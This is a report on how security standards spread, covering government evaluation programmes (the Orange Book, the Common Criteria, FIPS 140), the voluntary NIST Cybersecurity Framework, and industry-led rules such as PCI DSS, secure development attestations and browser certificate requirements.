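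RACF's problem was visible in the text of the criteria, but others arose because the people who applied the criteria hadn't written them. On an online forum that collected more than 2,500 entries, vendors and evaluators argued about what counted as a "named object" or how far the rules covered the operators in the machine room. Evaluators also began to demand detailed design documents even at C2, where the Orange Book requires very little. The evaluators made the final decision, so vendors hired people to write documents that their own engineers didn't use.

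High ratings rarely sold computers, so vendors had little reason to put up with all this. *Why the Security Market Has Not Worked Well*, another chapter of the National Academies' *Computers at Risk*, lists 20 ratings in force in late October 1990, seven years after the Orange Book came out. Fourteen were in the C classes, three were B1 and only three were higher.

Commercial customers did not want mandatory controls, and neither did many military users. When the Naval Research Laboratory tried a military email system built on the underlying security model, it found the system almost unusable. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security system in 1990 because too few people would buy it. IBM built a B2 version of an operating system for personal computers, then gave it to a consulting company that Walker had founded. Multics had a B2 rating and many admirers, but its owner was going to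 discontinue it.

*Computers at Risk* also reports interviews with vendors, who complained that evaluation was expensive and that they could not be sure of getting the rating they wanted. Customers told vendors what security they would like, but never said they would refuse a product without it. Even agencies that nominally required rated products tended to buy whatever was available and compatible with their existing systems. The report concluded that vendors had little incentive to seek ratings when the lack of one had not "detectably impaired sales".

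### C2 by '92

In July 1987 the government tried to create the missing demand. Its committee on national security systems issued a directive, known by the slogan "C2 by '92", that told federal agencies and their contractors to have C2-level access controls and auditing by 1992. It covered multi-user computers that held classified or sensitive information. The government settled for a class that ordinary commercial products could reach, and so gave up, at least for the time being, on using its purchasing power to get vendors to aim for the highest classes.

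Agencies followed the requirement unevenly. The National Academies committee looked at 30 federal requests for proposals from 1989. Thirteen called for products that met the standards of the NSA's centre and NIST, and five had no security requirements at all. The sample is small and predates the deadline. The committee also found that an Air Force purchasing office had dropped the C2 requirement from an order for personal computers because no conforming machines were on sale. If buyers would waive the requirement whenever no product met it, vendors had no reason to build one that did.

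A second gap was that, as the committee describes the directive, agencies had to install C2-level *controls*, which a vendor could claim to offer without an evaluation. The NSA's FAQ warned buyers about unevaluated products that had a rating in their name or that vendors described as "designed to meet" one.

Lipner nonetheless thinks the policy worked. The programme completed 20 evaluations from 1984 to 1990, 15 from 1991 to 1993, and 41 from 1994 to 1998. Most large vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, so a government buyer would eventually have had trouble finding a commercial one without a rating. The timing leaves some doubt, because the programme completed the most evaluations in 1994, two years after the deadline. Slow evaluations could explain the delay, but so could other changes in the market.

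### Ratings that arrived too late

By 1990 the centre was completing about five evaluations a year, according to the National Academies. One staff member told the committee, "We don't speed things up." The centre had few evaluators, and many of them had little experience building or analysing complex systems.

Vendors took three to six years to develop and release a product, and the evaluation tended to come near the end. This was hard to avoid because the government's rules required a final design before formal testing could begin. During testing, the vendor's engineers were already working on the next version. The centre often issued a rating for a product that newer technology had already replaced.

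The database company Sybase had an even harder time. It began work on a secure database in 1985, aiming for a B1 rating, and released it in February 1990. The NSA had not yet finished the document explaining how the Orange Book applied to databases, and the committee expected any official opinion to come at least six months after that. The Air Force had already adopted the product and would use it for a year before evaluators published anything about it.

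The criteria could also fall behind. In 1991 the National Research Council noted that no rated computer had been evaluated with network software, although many would be connected to networks. Installing that software voided the rating, so an agency that bought a C2 computer and connected it to the office network would no longer have the product that the NSA had tested.

The centre's remedy was a maintenance programme. It trained the vendor's staff to analyse each change, then extended the old rating to the new version if a review board agreed. This was faster than starting again, but it left much of the checking to the vendor itself.

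### Commercial laboratories and the Common Criteria

The NSA would not evaluate foreign vendors' products, which encouraged other governments to write their own criteria. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Britain published a joint draft in 1990 that graded features and assurance separately. American companies that sold in Europe then faced two evaluations under different rules.

The American programme changed in two ways during the 1990s. First, the NSA and NIST moved the work to commercial laboratories, starting with the lower classes. Free government testing ended, and the NSA's *Frequently Asked Questions (V4)* explains that a vendor instead hired an authorised laboratory and negotiated the price with it. Second, governments merged their criteria into an international standard, the Common Criteria, which replaced both the Orange Book and the European scheme at the end of the decade.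 By the time of Lipner's history, 17 countries were carrying out evaluations under it and nine more accepted the results.

Far more products went through the new system, even though vendors now had to pay. Smith found 200 to 300 Common Criteria evaluations a year from 2007, whereas the Orange Book programme had never completed more than 17 in a year. A mid-level evaluation cost $150,000 to $350,000 and took nine to 25 months, according to a 2006 report by Congress's audit office that Smith cites. A certificate that several governments recognised was worth more to a vendor, and the standard covered many more kinds of product, from smart cards to the odometers in commercial lorries.

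Evaluation still did not become a general baseline. Smith estimated from product reviews in security magazines from 2003 and 2004 that only 3% to 6% of security products had been evaluated. The share for firewalls was closer to 20%. Many vendors went through the process only once.

By 2005 some of the governments involved were questioning whether the process was worthwhile, because independent researchers were finding as many security flaws in evaluated products as in unevaluated ones. In 2014 the American scheme announced that broad evaluation of operating systems, the main use of the Orange Book, did not improve security enough to justify its cost. It would run narrow tests of specific features instead.

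### The case that the Orange Book succeeded

Defenders of the programme point to changes in ordinary products. In 1980 the commercial systems that dominated the market had no security features, according to the National Academies. By 1990 a significant number had discretionary access control, and many people in the field credited government policy. The market could have spread the change beyond government buyers, because vendors could charge extra for a new security feature for only a year or two before customers expected it as standard. Individual logins, file permissions and audit records, all of which C2 requires, are now common.

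Lipner takes this argument seriously and calls the case for success "stronger" if the aim was to raise the general level of security. But vendors might have added the same features anyway. Computers were gaining more users and connections, and customers would probably have wanted passwords and permissions without the NSA. Nobody has a comparison that could settle this. Lipner concludes that the programme did more harm than good, because it drew researchers and vendors into years of work on mandatory controls and paperwork that customers did not value. Lipner also credits it with setting the precedent for government evaluation of commercial products and with leading, after twenty years, to international cooperation.

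Roger Schell, who helped to found the NSA's centre, claims that the top of the scale worked. At a 2013 panel that Smith describes, he argued that a properly evaluated system should never need a security patch. He and some NSA veterans cited a Multics machine that had run at the agency for 20 years without one. Smith replies that other Multics systems did get fixes, and that going unpatched for 20 years does not show that a machine is secure. Even if Schell is right about the engineering, hardly anyone bought the systems, so his argument supports the criteria but not the voluntary programme.

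### FIPS 140: testing with a customer attached

A narrower American programme has lasted much longer. It validates products against FIPS 140, the government's security standard for cryptographic modules, which are the hardware or software that encrypts data and manages the keys. Vendors don't have to seek validation, but federal agencies must use validated modules when they protect sensitive information with cryptography, so a vendor without a certificate can't make those sales.

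NIST's *Modules In Process* describes the steps. The vendor hires an accredited private laboratory, which tests the module and sends NIST the results with a signed recommendation. NIST charges a fee for most new work it reviews, and when a fee is due, the module goes no further until NIST receives it. Government reviewers then check the file, send questions to the laboratory, and issue a certificate once they are satisfied.

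Certificates also go out of date. In September 2026, NIST moved every certificate under the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, to "historical" status. Allison's *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*, a post for a software company that sells validated products, quotes NIST's advice that agencies "should not include" modules with historical certificates in new purchases. The post adds that defence contractors that rely on these modules could have trouble in audits. The requirement therefore also affects private companies that work for the government.

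NIST's *Modules In Process List* gives some idea of how widely validation has spread. On November 30, 2026 it had 181 modules, from companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Samsung, Nokia, Toshiba and the Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud and Hikvision. The products include door locks, postage meters and solid-state drives. Most of these companies sell mainly to private customers, who get the validated module whether or not they asked for it. The list doesn't show how many private customers insist on a certificate, so it is better evidence that sellers have adopted validation than that private customers demand it.

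This popularity has led to a long queue. Corsec, a consultancy that helps vendors through validation, put the government's part of the wait for modules under the current version, FIPS 140-3, at 647 days in October 2023 and 728 days in May 2024 (*Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*). NIST responded in 2024 with interim certificates, which last two years and are based on a lighter review. The testing laboratory atsec thought this review fell short of the purpose of certification (*The NCCoE's Automation of the CMVP*, 2024). Lawlor (2025), of another laboratory, wrote that the interim certificates did not shorten the wait much and estimated that the whole programme had about 15 staff.

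The queue has since shrunk. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), from a project that tracks the list, recorded 244 modules in July 2026 and 181 at the end of November. By then, only 13 of the modules that NIST named were waiting for a review to start, and nine of those had joined that stage within the previous five weeks. The whole process still takes months. A module that the vendor SafeLogic submitted on May 19, 2026 was still going back and forth between the laboratory and NIST at the end of November.

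Updates remain a problem, as they were for the Orange Book. A security patch can change a module enough to invalidate its certificate. Federal users must then choose between staying ahead of attackers and keeping validated status, which NIST's NCCoE calls a "dilemma" on its project page, *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*. In their April 2026 draft, *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, Celi, Calis and colleagues admit that reviews have struggled to keep up with the number of modules and the pace of software releases. They demonstrate a system in which laboratories submit test evidence in a standard format that computers can help to check.

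### Free tests and firm customers

The Orange Book programme evaluated 76 products in fifteen years, while 181 modules were in the FIPS 140 process on a single day in November 2026. The Orange Book tests were free, but FIPS 140 vendors pay a laboratory and, usually, the government as well. The fee seems to have mattered much less than whether a large customer would refuse untested products.

Other differences between the two programmes weaken the comparison. A cryptographic module is much smaller than an operating system, the computer industry is far bigger than it was in 1990, and buyers already wanted encryption, whereas few wanted mandatory access control. The Orange Book's own figures provide a second check, because the tests were free at every class but the 1987 directive called only for C2. C2 drew 32 evaluations, while the three highest classes together drew 15. B1 fits the pattern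 less well, because it drew 28 evaluations without a general directive. However, Lipner warns that repeat evaluations inflate that number, and some of the products were workstations that also had to meet a Defense Intelligence Agency specification, so they too had a government customer.

Delay seems to have mattered less than vendors suggested in 1990, when they complained that slow evaluations made ratings hardly worth having. Most of them did not go beyond the lower classes. In 2024, FIPS 140 vendors waited about two years, roughly twice as long as a C2 evaluation took in 1998, but they kept submitting modules because they could not sell to the government without a certificate.

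## How did the voluntary NIST Cybersecurity Framework become an expected baseline?

The NIST Cybersecurity Framework, first published in 2014, is a voluntary guide to managing security risks across a whole organisation. Unlike Orange Book evaluations of products and FIPS 140 testing of cryptographic modules, it has no pass mark. Most of the largest American companies now tell investors that they follow NIST's guidance, but there is much less evidence about how they and other organisations use it.

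### What the framework contains

The current edition, version 2.0, consists of a core, profiles and tiers (NIST, 2024). The core lists outcomes that a well-run security programme would achieve, such as understanding which legal and contractual duties apply. It groups them under six functions, which divide into 22 categories and then into subcategories.

| Function | What it covers | Categories |
|---|---|---|
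| Govern | Strategy, roles, policy and oversight, including of suppliers | 6 |
| Identify | What the organisation owns and what risks it faces | 3 |
| Protect | Safeguards such as access control, training and data security | 5 |
| Detect | Finding and analysing possible attacks | 2 |
| Respond | Managing, reporting and containing an incident | 4 |
| Recover | Restoring normal operations | 2 |

An organisation turns the core into a plan by writing a current profile, which records the outcomes it achieves now, and a target profile, which records the outcomes it wants to achieve. It then compares the two and works out how to close the gaps. Organisations with similar needs, such as companies in one industry, can share a community profile and base their own targets on it.

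The four tiers describe how systematic an organisation's risk management is. They run from "partial", where the organisation deals with problems as they come up, through "risk informed" and "repeatable" to "adaptive", where it keeps improving its practices. NIST encourages organisations to move up when their risks or legal duties are greater, or when the benefits justify the cost, but it doesn't set the top tier as a goal for everyone.

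The framework has no pass mark because each organisation sets its own target. NIST writes that the document "does not prescribe outcomes nor how they may be achieved", and that the core is not a checklist. Suppose two water utilities find that they have never rehearsed restoring their systems after an attack. One sets a target of rehearsing every year, while the other decides that a written plan is enough. Both have used the framework properly and can truthfully say that they follow it.

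### From executive order to version 2.0

The framework began as a substitute for legislation. In 2011 and 2012, Congress considered several bills to protect critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, from cyberattack, but passed none. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2013 Cybersecurity Executive Order* (2014), the White House then issued an order that combined voluntary effort with regulators' existing powers.

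President Obama signed *Executive Order 13636* on February 12, 2013. Its section on the framework is titled "Baseline Framework to Reduce Cyber Risk to Critical Infrastructure", so the government wanted a baseline from the start. The order gave NIST a year to write the framework, with open public review, and NIST published the first version exactly a year later.

The order gave regulators no new powers, but it put some pressure on infrastructure owners to join the voluntary program. The secretary of homeland security had to list the infrastructure where a cyberattack could be catastrophic and confidentially notify its owners. Other agencies had to report to the president every year on how far those owners were taking part. The order also asked officials to recommend incentives for joining and to study whether government contracts should include security standards.

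Congress wrote NIST's role into law in December 2014. In May 2017, Executive Order 13800 directed federal agencies to use the framework themselves and to report on their plans within 90 days. This requirement did not bring quick results. By May 2018 the government had judged 71 of 96 agencies to be at risk or at high risk, partly because they had not adopted elements of the framework, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

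NIST issued a modest update, version 1.1, in April 2018 and version 2.0 on February 26, 2024. Version 2.0 added the "govern" function, put more emphasis on suppliers, and dropped "critical infrastructure" from the title because organisations of every kind were using the framework. In July 2026, the market-research firm IDC (2026) still recommended version 2.0 to companies with mature security programmes, alongside the international standard ISO 27001.

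### Who helped to write it, and what they gained

NIST wrote the first version through a series of meetings around the country with organisations of all sizes. Intel, one of the companies that took part, tested the framework in a pilot project and published the results. ISACA, an association of information-systems professionals, also took part and later offered a course and a professional certification in the framework. In 2015, GAO surveyed participants for *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, the first of its reviews, and found that they were generally satisfied with NIST's approach.

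Large companies had good reasons to be satisfied with the order. It directed NIST to use existing voluntary standards and industry practices "to the fullest extent possible". The White House's *Cybersecurity* page, which explained the order, acknowledged that some private companies already had strong controls. Those companies could expect the framework to resemble what they were already doing, while companies with weaker security would have to catch up. The order also barred officials from putting commercial IT products or consumer IT services on the list of infrastructure at greatest risk, which helped technology companies in particular.

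The framework gave large buyers a tool for managing their suppliers. In February 2016, NIST's *Cybersecurity "Rosetta Stone" Celebrates Two Years of Success* quoted a financial industry report that described institutions using the framework to communicate "expectations and requirements" to vendors. A bank that had helped to shape the framework could therefore question its suppliers in terms the bank already used.

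The companies may also have preferred a flexible framework to the bills that Congress had just failed to pass. This is plausible but hard to prove, because companies that sincerely wanted better security would also have gone to the meetings.

### Regulators and contracts

The 2013 order gave regulators a way to make the framework binding. They had to compare their existing rules with NIST's preliminary version and report within 90 days on whether they had authority to set requirements based on it. If their rules fell short, they had to propose action. The order only "encouraged" independent regulatory agencies to do something similar.

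The framework's release in 2014 was followed mostly by guidance on using it. For example, the Energy Department worked with owners and operators on a guide for the energy sector, according to the department's *Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity (EO 13636)*. By February 2018, 12 of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors had reviewed the framework and, where they thought it necessary, produced guidance or other material on how to use it.

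GAO reported in 2022 that the framework's profile for the financial sector was not a requirement, even though finance is where one might most expect regulators to use the framework in their examinations. An industry council had written the profile to match the framework's functions to existing financial regulations, so that a bank could use one assessment for several purposes. The council was still asking regulators to recognise or adopt it. Treasury officials told GAO that financial firms were unlikely to implement the framework unless regulators required it. In several other sectors, industry councils complained that existing rules made it harder to adopt the framework.

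When the government urgently wanted specific protections, it required them rather than relying on the voluntary framework. After a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline in May 2021, the Department of Homeland Security ordered critical pipeline operators to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, report incidents and take other listed steps.

The Defense Department showed the same preference for a stricter document in its contracts. By June 2020, about 95% of them, excluding those for off-the-shelf products, contained a clause requiring security measures from another NIST publication, Special Publication 800-171. The department had matched those measures to the framework's functions, so GAO accepted the figure as evidence that the defence industry had adopted the framework. The figure does not measure whether contractors complied with the clause, and the department's inspector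 general had found in July 2019 that officials were not consistently checking.

### What companies tell investors

The clearest evidence that expectations changed comes from companies' annual reports and the proxy statements they send to shareholders before a vote. The accounting firm EY has counted how many of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, say in these documents that they align their security with NIST's guidance. The figures for odd years come from EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025), which covers 80 companies. Those for even years come from the 2024 edition, which may not cover the same companies.

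| Year | Companies naming NIST |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 1% |
| 2019 | 3% |
| 2020 | 3% |
| 2021 | 9% |
| 2022 | 14% |
| 2023 | 22% |
| 2024 | 47% |
| 2025 | 64% |

The share more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, just after new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules began requiring companies to describe how their boards oversee cyber risk. The rules took effect in December 2023, according to an account of EY's figures by NACD, an association of company directors. *Cybersecurity Oversight Disclosures* (Bew and Hynes, 2026), a guide for directors, still classes naming a framework as a voluntary disclosure. So mandatory reporting rules probably prompted many companies to mention a voluntary standard.

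It probably did not prompt most of them to start using the framework. NIST listed Bank of America, Apple, Intel and the insurer AIG among the framework's users as early as 2016, when almost no large company mentioned NIST to investors. Other disclosures jumped at the same time. The share of companies that reported using an outside security adviser rose from 43% in 2023 to 99% in 2025, and more than half of the country's largest companies are unlikely to have hired their first adviser in those two years. EY's category is also slightly too broad, because it counts any mention of alignment with NIST, which publishes other security standards.

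The figures are better evidence of what companies think investors expect to hear. In *Cyber and AI Oversight Disclosures*, Niemann (2025) advises directors to ask which external framework the company uses, why it chose that one, and whether it would choose it again. Bew and Hynes suggest that directors also compare the company's disclosures with its competitors'. A board that follows this advice will find it awkward to have no framework to name. By 2025, only 27% of EY's sample named none.

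The expectation is weaker among smaller companies. Hyperproof, which sells compliance software, reviewed more than 2,000 annual reports and found that 29% named the NIST framework. About half cited some framework, attestation or outside regulatory requirement.

### How many organisations use it?

The best-known adoption figure is that 30% of American organisations used the framework by early 2016, with 50% projected by 2020. It comes from the research company Gartner by way of NIST's anniversary article, which does not give the sample or define "use". *The Increasing Popularity of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework*, a blog post by the security vendor Tanium, repeated it as the share that had adopted the framework "or some portion of it", which is a much easier test to meet.

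Other surveys describe their samples, but the samples are small or unrepresentative. The government figures below come from GAO's 2022 review.

| Sponsor and date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, late 2019 | 100 small and midsize businesses, all in information technology | 63 used the framework, alone or with others |
| Energy Department, by 2022 | Poll sent to 145 experts at 77 energy companies | 71% of respondents used it, most of them alongside the department's own model |
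| Environmental Protection Agency, October 2021 | 264 water utilities eligible for a voluntary assessment | 146 (55%) had adopted it |

People who answer a survey about security frameworks probably view them more favorably than people who don't respond. The Agriculture Department sent its questions to about 350 representatives of the food and farming sector and got too few replies to use.

GAO has complained about this lack of knowledge for years. In 2015 it found that the Department of Homeland Security had no way to measure whether its promotion of the framework was working. In 2018 none of the 16 sectors' industry councils had a measure of adoption. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) found that most of the agencies responsible for the sectors still had no method for determining adoption. Gartner had expected use to reach 50% by that year. By the 2022 review, agencies had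 determined adoption in three sectors, taken first steps in four, and done nothing in the other nine.

Even the three successes provide little evidence about voluntary adoption. One was the defence industry, where the department counted contracts with a mandatory clause. Another was government facilities, where the 2017 order had already required federal agencies to use the framework. Only the water sector's figure measured something organisations could freely decline, and it covered 264 utilities eligible for one programme.

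The agencies had some excuses. The Treasury had no authority to make banks answer its questions, and several agencies pointed out that organisations do not have to report using a voluntary framework. But the 2013 order required the framework to include guidance on measuring how well an organisation was implementing it, and NIST did not launch its measurement programme until September 2020.

### What "adopted" means

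A water utility could count as an adopter of the framework while carrying out half or less of its activities. The 146 utilities counted as adopters initially reported carrying out 38% of the activities on average, and 50% after two follow-up assessments. The Environmental Protection Agency could fairly call this an improvement of about 32%.

*NIST Cybersecurity Framework Adoption Linked to Higher Security Confidence* (2016), a Tenable survey of 338 American security professionals, reported that 70% of respondents considered the framework best practice. But 64% of those whose organisations used it said they applied only some of its recommended controls. Tenable sells software for following the framework, so it had an interest in showing that the framework was popular and that companies needed help with it.

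NIST tells organisations to tailor the framework to their needs, so partial use is not necessarily a failure. A small company might sensibly decide that half of the outcomes don't matter much to it. However, an outsider can't distinguish that company from one that skipped half of them because they were expensive. The framework has high participation, at least among large companies, but nobody can properly test whether companies do what they promised, because each company decides what to promise.

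The popular account claims more than the data support. The framework is probably widely used, since every survey with a stated sample found many users and people had downloaded it about 1.6 million times by October 2021. But the evidence doesn't show what percentage of all American organisations use it, let alone that most of them have met a common minimum. Several states give legal protection to companies that follow the framework, so the vagueness of "follow" matters in practice.

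### A shared vocabulary as the achievement

Defenders of the framework can answer that these criticisms apply the wrong test. On their view, NIST meant to give people in different industries, and at different levels of the same company, a common way to talk about security. The framework should therefore be judged by whether people use it, and it doesn't need to define a passing level of security.

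Decent evidence supports this view. The financial industry report that NIST quoted in 2016 said that the framework helped to translate each sector's jargon, and that security chiefs were using it to win support for projects inside their companies. Officials responsible for government facilities told GAO that the framework gave agencies a common language for understanding cyber risk. All 12 organisations in GAO's 2020 review were using it voluntarily and reported benefits, such as a better ability to identify risks. Foreign governments have also adopted the framework, and it is available in Arabic, Japanese, Polish and several other languages.

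The lack of a pass mark probably helped the framework spread. Adopting it placed little burden on a company, which could keep the standards it already used because NIST publishes tables that match the framework's outcomes to other standards and regulations. The framework required much less than the Orange Book's higher classes, and many more organisations used it, although most never had to show anyone the results.

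A common vocabulary also makes stricter rules easier to write and compare. The Defense Department could match its contract requirements to the framework's functions, and the banks could do the same with their regulations. In both cases, the enforceable requirements came from other documents. A bank can use the framework to ask a supplier how it would recover from an attack, but it needs its own standard to decide whether the answer is good enough.

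## How did security practices started by companies spread to whole industries?

Four security practices began with companies rather than the government. Visa wrote security rules for shops that take its cards, Microsoft developed a method for writing safer software, browser makers and certificate issuers agreed on rules for proving a website's identity, and Google set a deadline for fixing software flaws. The card and certificate rules now cover nearly everyone in their industries. The software method was for a time a condition of selling to the US government. Deadlines for fixing flaws are getting shorter, but they still depend on whoever finds the flaw.

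### The payment card standard

Visa announced a security programme for merchants in 1999 and put it into force in 2001, according to Worldpay, a payment processor. Mastercard, American Express and Discover followed with their own programmes, so a shop that took all four cards had to follow four sets of rules. In 2004 Visa and Mastercard produced a common standard, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Visa's *Security Standards* lists 12 basic requirements, including installing a firewall and replacing default passwords on equipment. In September 2006 a council founded by the five largest card companies took over the standard, but Visa kept control of its own enforcement.

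Visa could impose security rules on merchants through their banks, without any new law. A shop signs a contract with an acquirer, the bank that processes its card payments, and the acquirer has to follow Visa's rules to take part in the network. Those rules, summarised in Visa's *Account information security program and PCI*, make acquirers responsible for their merchants' compliance. If a shop falls short, Visa can fine the acquirer, which can recover the money from the shop or drop it as a customer. *PCI DSS and Card Brands*, a guide from the law firm Manatt, warns that a business that refuses to comply can lose the ability to accept cards at all.

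Fines alone raised compliance slowly. Visa collected $3.4 million in fines in 2005 and $4.6 million in 2006, according to insideARM's *Visa USA Pledges $20 Million in Incentives*. But in December 2006, only 36% of its largest merchants, those with more than six million transactions a year, met the standard, according to American Banker's *Visa Offers Compliance Awards*.

That month Visa firmed up its deadlines and set aside $20 million to reward acquirers whose merchants complied. Acquirers would have to pay $5,000 to $25,000 a month for each large or medium-sized merchant that missed its deadline in late 2007, according to Finextra's *Visa introduces $20m acquirer incentive programme for PCI compliance*. From October 2007, transactions would qualify for Visa's lower rates only if the merchant complied.

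The discounted rates probably mattered more than the fines to the biggest chains. A fine of $25,000 a month is $300,000 a year, which works out to five cents per transaction for a shop with six million transactions a year, but only a twentieth of a cent for a chain with 600 million. The cost of losing a discount grows with every sale. eWeek's *Visa Relaxes Retail Credit Card Security Threats* reported that Visa turned to discounts because the threat of fines had achieved so little, and that it softened its penalties slightly in 2007, when few retailers were ready.

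By the September 2007 deadline, nearly two-thirds of the largest American merchants had shown Visa that they complied, according to Business Travel News' *Merchants Accept Data Rules*. This was almost three years after the joint standard and six years after Visa's own rules came into force. The deadlines, fines and rates all arrived within about a year, so we can't tell from the figures which of them led merchants to comply.

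State law came late. In 2007 Minnesota banned merchants from keeping certain card data more than 48 hours after a transaction is authorised. Nevada went further in 2009 and required every business in the state that accepts cards to follow the whole standard. In return, the law gave businesses that complied protection from liability, as InfoLawGroup's *Nevada Law Incorporates PCI and Provides a Liability Safe Harbor* (2009) explains.

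Nevada's statute, which FindLaw reproduces, refers to the "current version" of PCI DSS, so the card companies' council can change what Nevada merchants must do without a vote in the state legislature. According to Knowledge (XXG)'s *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, the legal scholars Edward Morse and Vasant Raval have argued that such laws let card networks shift the cost of fraud from card-issuing banks to merchants. This is a serious objection to treating PCI DSS as a model of industry self-regulation, because the companies that wrote the rules were mostly not the ones that paid to follow them.

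### Microsoft's development method and the federal form

In 2001 several computer worms spread through flaws in Microsoft's products. Bill Gates told staff in January 2002 to put security ahead of new features, and in 2004 the company made its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) compulsory for most of its products. Lipner, who wrote a history of the Orange Book, helped design the SDL.

The SDL covers how engineers build a product, whereas the Orange Book's evaluators mostly judged a product near the end of its development. Before writing a feature, engineers work out how an attacker might abuse it. They avoid programming functions that have often caused security holes, scan the code with automated tools, and feed the program malformed input to see whether it crashes. A security team reviews the result before release, and the company prepares to handle any flaws that these steps missed.

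Microsoft published its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), and other large software companies developed similar methods. But the company could not make rivals or small suppliers follow it. Microsoft's influence on government came through NIST, which issued the first version of its Secure Software Development Framework in 2020 and the current one, Special Publication 800-218, in February 2022. The framework collects practices that were already in use and cites documents that describe each one. The SDL was an important early source, but NIST also cites many others, including guides from industry associations and international standards.

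The federal government became interested in enforcing these practices after the United States discovered in 2020 that hackers had slipped malicious code into an update from the software company SolarWinds that many agencies installed. President Biden ordered new rules for federal software suppliers in May 2021. In September 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies are run, issued memorandum M-22-18. Before using a company's software, agencies now had to get an attestation, which is the company's own signed statement that it followed secure development practices.

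CISA finished the standard form for these statements in March 2024, and the first were due in June, twenty years after Microsoft made the SDL compulsory. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* describes the form as an attempt to standardise how the government judged its software supply chain. A supplier could attest without an outside inspection, but a company that knowingly lies to the government to win a sale can face a fraud case. Another law firm's alert, *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026), notes that the requirement had created some uncertainty for contractors.

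OMB withdrew the requirement on January 23, 2026. Vought (2026), in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, a memorandum from OMB's director to the heads of agencies, sets these terms:

- M-22-18 and a companion memorandum, M-23-16, no longer apply.
- Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, and write security policies that suit their own risks and missions.
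- An agency may go on using the attestation form if it chooses. It may also write contracts that require a supplier to provide, on request, a list of the components in its software.
- NIST's framework remains available as a reference, but the memorandum does not require agencies to use it.

Vought argued that the old policy imposed "unproven and burdensome" processes and put compliance ahead of real spending on security. He also objected that it ignored insecure hardware. He was right that the form dealt with software, but that is a reason to add a rule for hardware rather than to drop the one for software. The memorandum contains no data to support the complaint about compliance. Suppliers had been submitting forms for only about nineteen months, which left little time to find out whether the attestations had improved anything.

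Agencies can still ask suppliers for the attestation form after the withdrawal. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) says the Biden administration's materials remain available as optional resources, and Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) predicts that each agency will develop its own requirements. If one large agency keeps asking for the form, a supplier that wants its business will have to do the required work, and the supplier's other customers will benefit too. But a supplier that sells only to agencies that drop the form no longer has to sign anything. The attestation rule did not survive a change of government, although companies that already used secure development methods had no obvious reason to stop.

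### Website certificates

When someone visits a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a file that links the web address to the site's encryption key. An outside company, the certificate issuer, checks that whoever requests the certificate controls the address before signing the file. The browser accepts the certificate only if the browser's maker trusts the issuer. Otherwise, the visitor usually sees a warning instead of the website.

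In 2011 hackers broke into the Dutch issuer DigiNotar and created false certificates. The Register (2011) noted that about 650 organisations could issue certificates that the main browsers trusted, and a failure at any one of them could endanger users everywhere. Good behaviour by the leading issuers alone would therefore not have been enough to protect users.

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of issuers and browser makers that dates from 2006, was already working on common rules. It adopted them in November 2011, when its members were 40 issuers and seven software makers. The rules covered, for example, how to check an applicant's identity, how strong the encryption must be and how often an issuer needs an audit. According to the Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted Certificates* (2011), the rules were not mandatory for issuers until browser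 makers adopted and enforced them.

The CA/Browser Forum (2011) reported that thirteen issuers, which together accounted for more than 94% of valid public certificates, had quickly committed to follow the rules by July 2012. The Forum also asked browser makers to make the rules a condition of trusting an issuer, but The Register doubted whether browser makers would enforce the rules. In January, Kathleen Wilson (2012) proposed in *Updating Mozilla's CA Certificate Policy in regards to CABForum BRs* that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, require every issuer in its programme to comply.

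In 2019 Google proposed cutting the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to 398. A certificate records who controlled a web address when the issuer checked, and the record becomes less reliable over time because people sell addresses or let them lapse. All seven browser-side members supported the proposal, but it failed because it needed two-thirds of the issuers' votes and got only 11, with 20 against (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC022v2*, 2019).

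Apple imposed the limit anyway. In March 2020, Clint Wilson announced for Apple in *About upcoming limits on trusted certificates* (2020) that new certificates would have to meet the 398-day limit from September 1. Issuers could still sell two-year certificates, but these would not work properly on iPhones or Macs, so few website owners would want to buy them. In the same discussion, Mozilla's Kathleen Wilson wrote that she would have preferred an agreement in the Forum, but that "the ball is already rolling", and proposed that Mozilla adopt the limit too.

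Five years later Apple proposed a much steeper cut, to 47 days by March 2029. This time 25 issuers voted in favour, five abstained and none voted against, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). Six of the issuers in favour had opposed the milder limit in 2019: Certum, D-TRUST, GlobalSign, GoDaddy, Izenpe and SwissSign.

The issuers may have changed their minds on the merits. Software that renews certificates automatically had become more common, which made short certificate lifetimes less of a burden, and the new schedule gave issuers years to prepare. But they had also learned in 2020 that outvoting the browser makers could not protect them. The maximum lifetime first fell to 200 days, in March 2026. It falls to 100 days in March 2027, according to *TLS/SSL Certificate Validity*, a guide to the schedule for customers of the issuer DigiCert.

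### How Entrust lost the browsers' trust

Entrust was one of the thirteen issuers that committed to the rules in 2011. On June 27, 2024, Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve, which Entrust's public incident reports had documented. Google concluded that the benefit of trusting the company no longer justified the risk.

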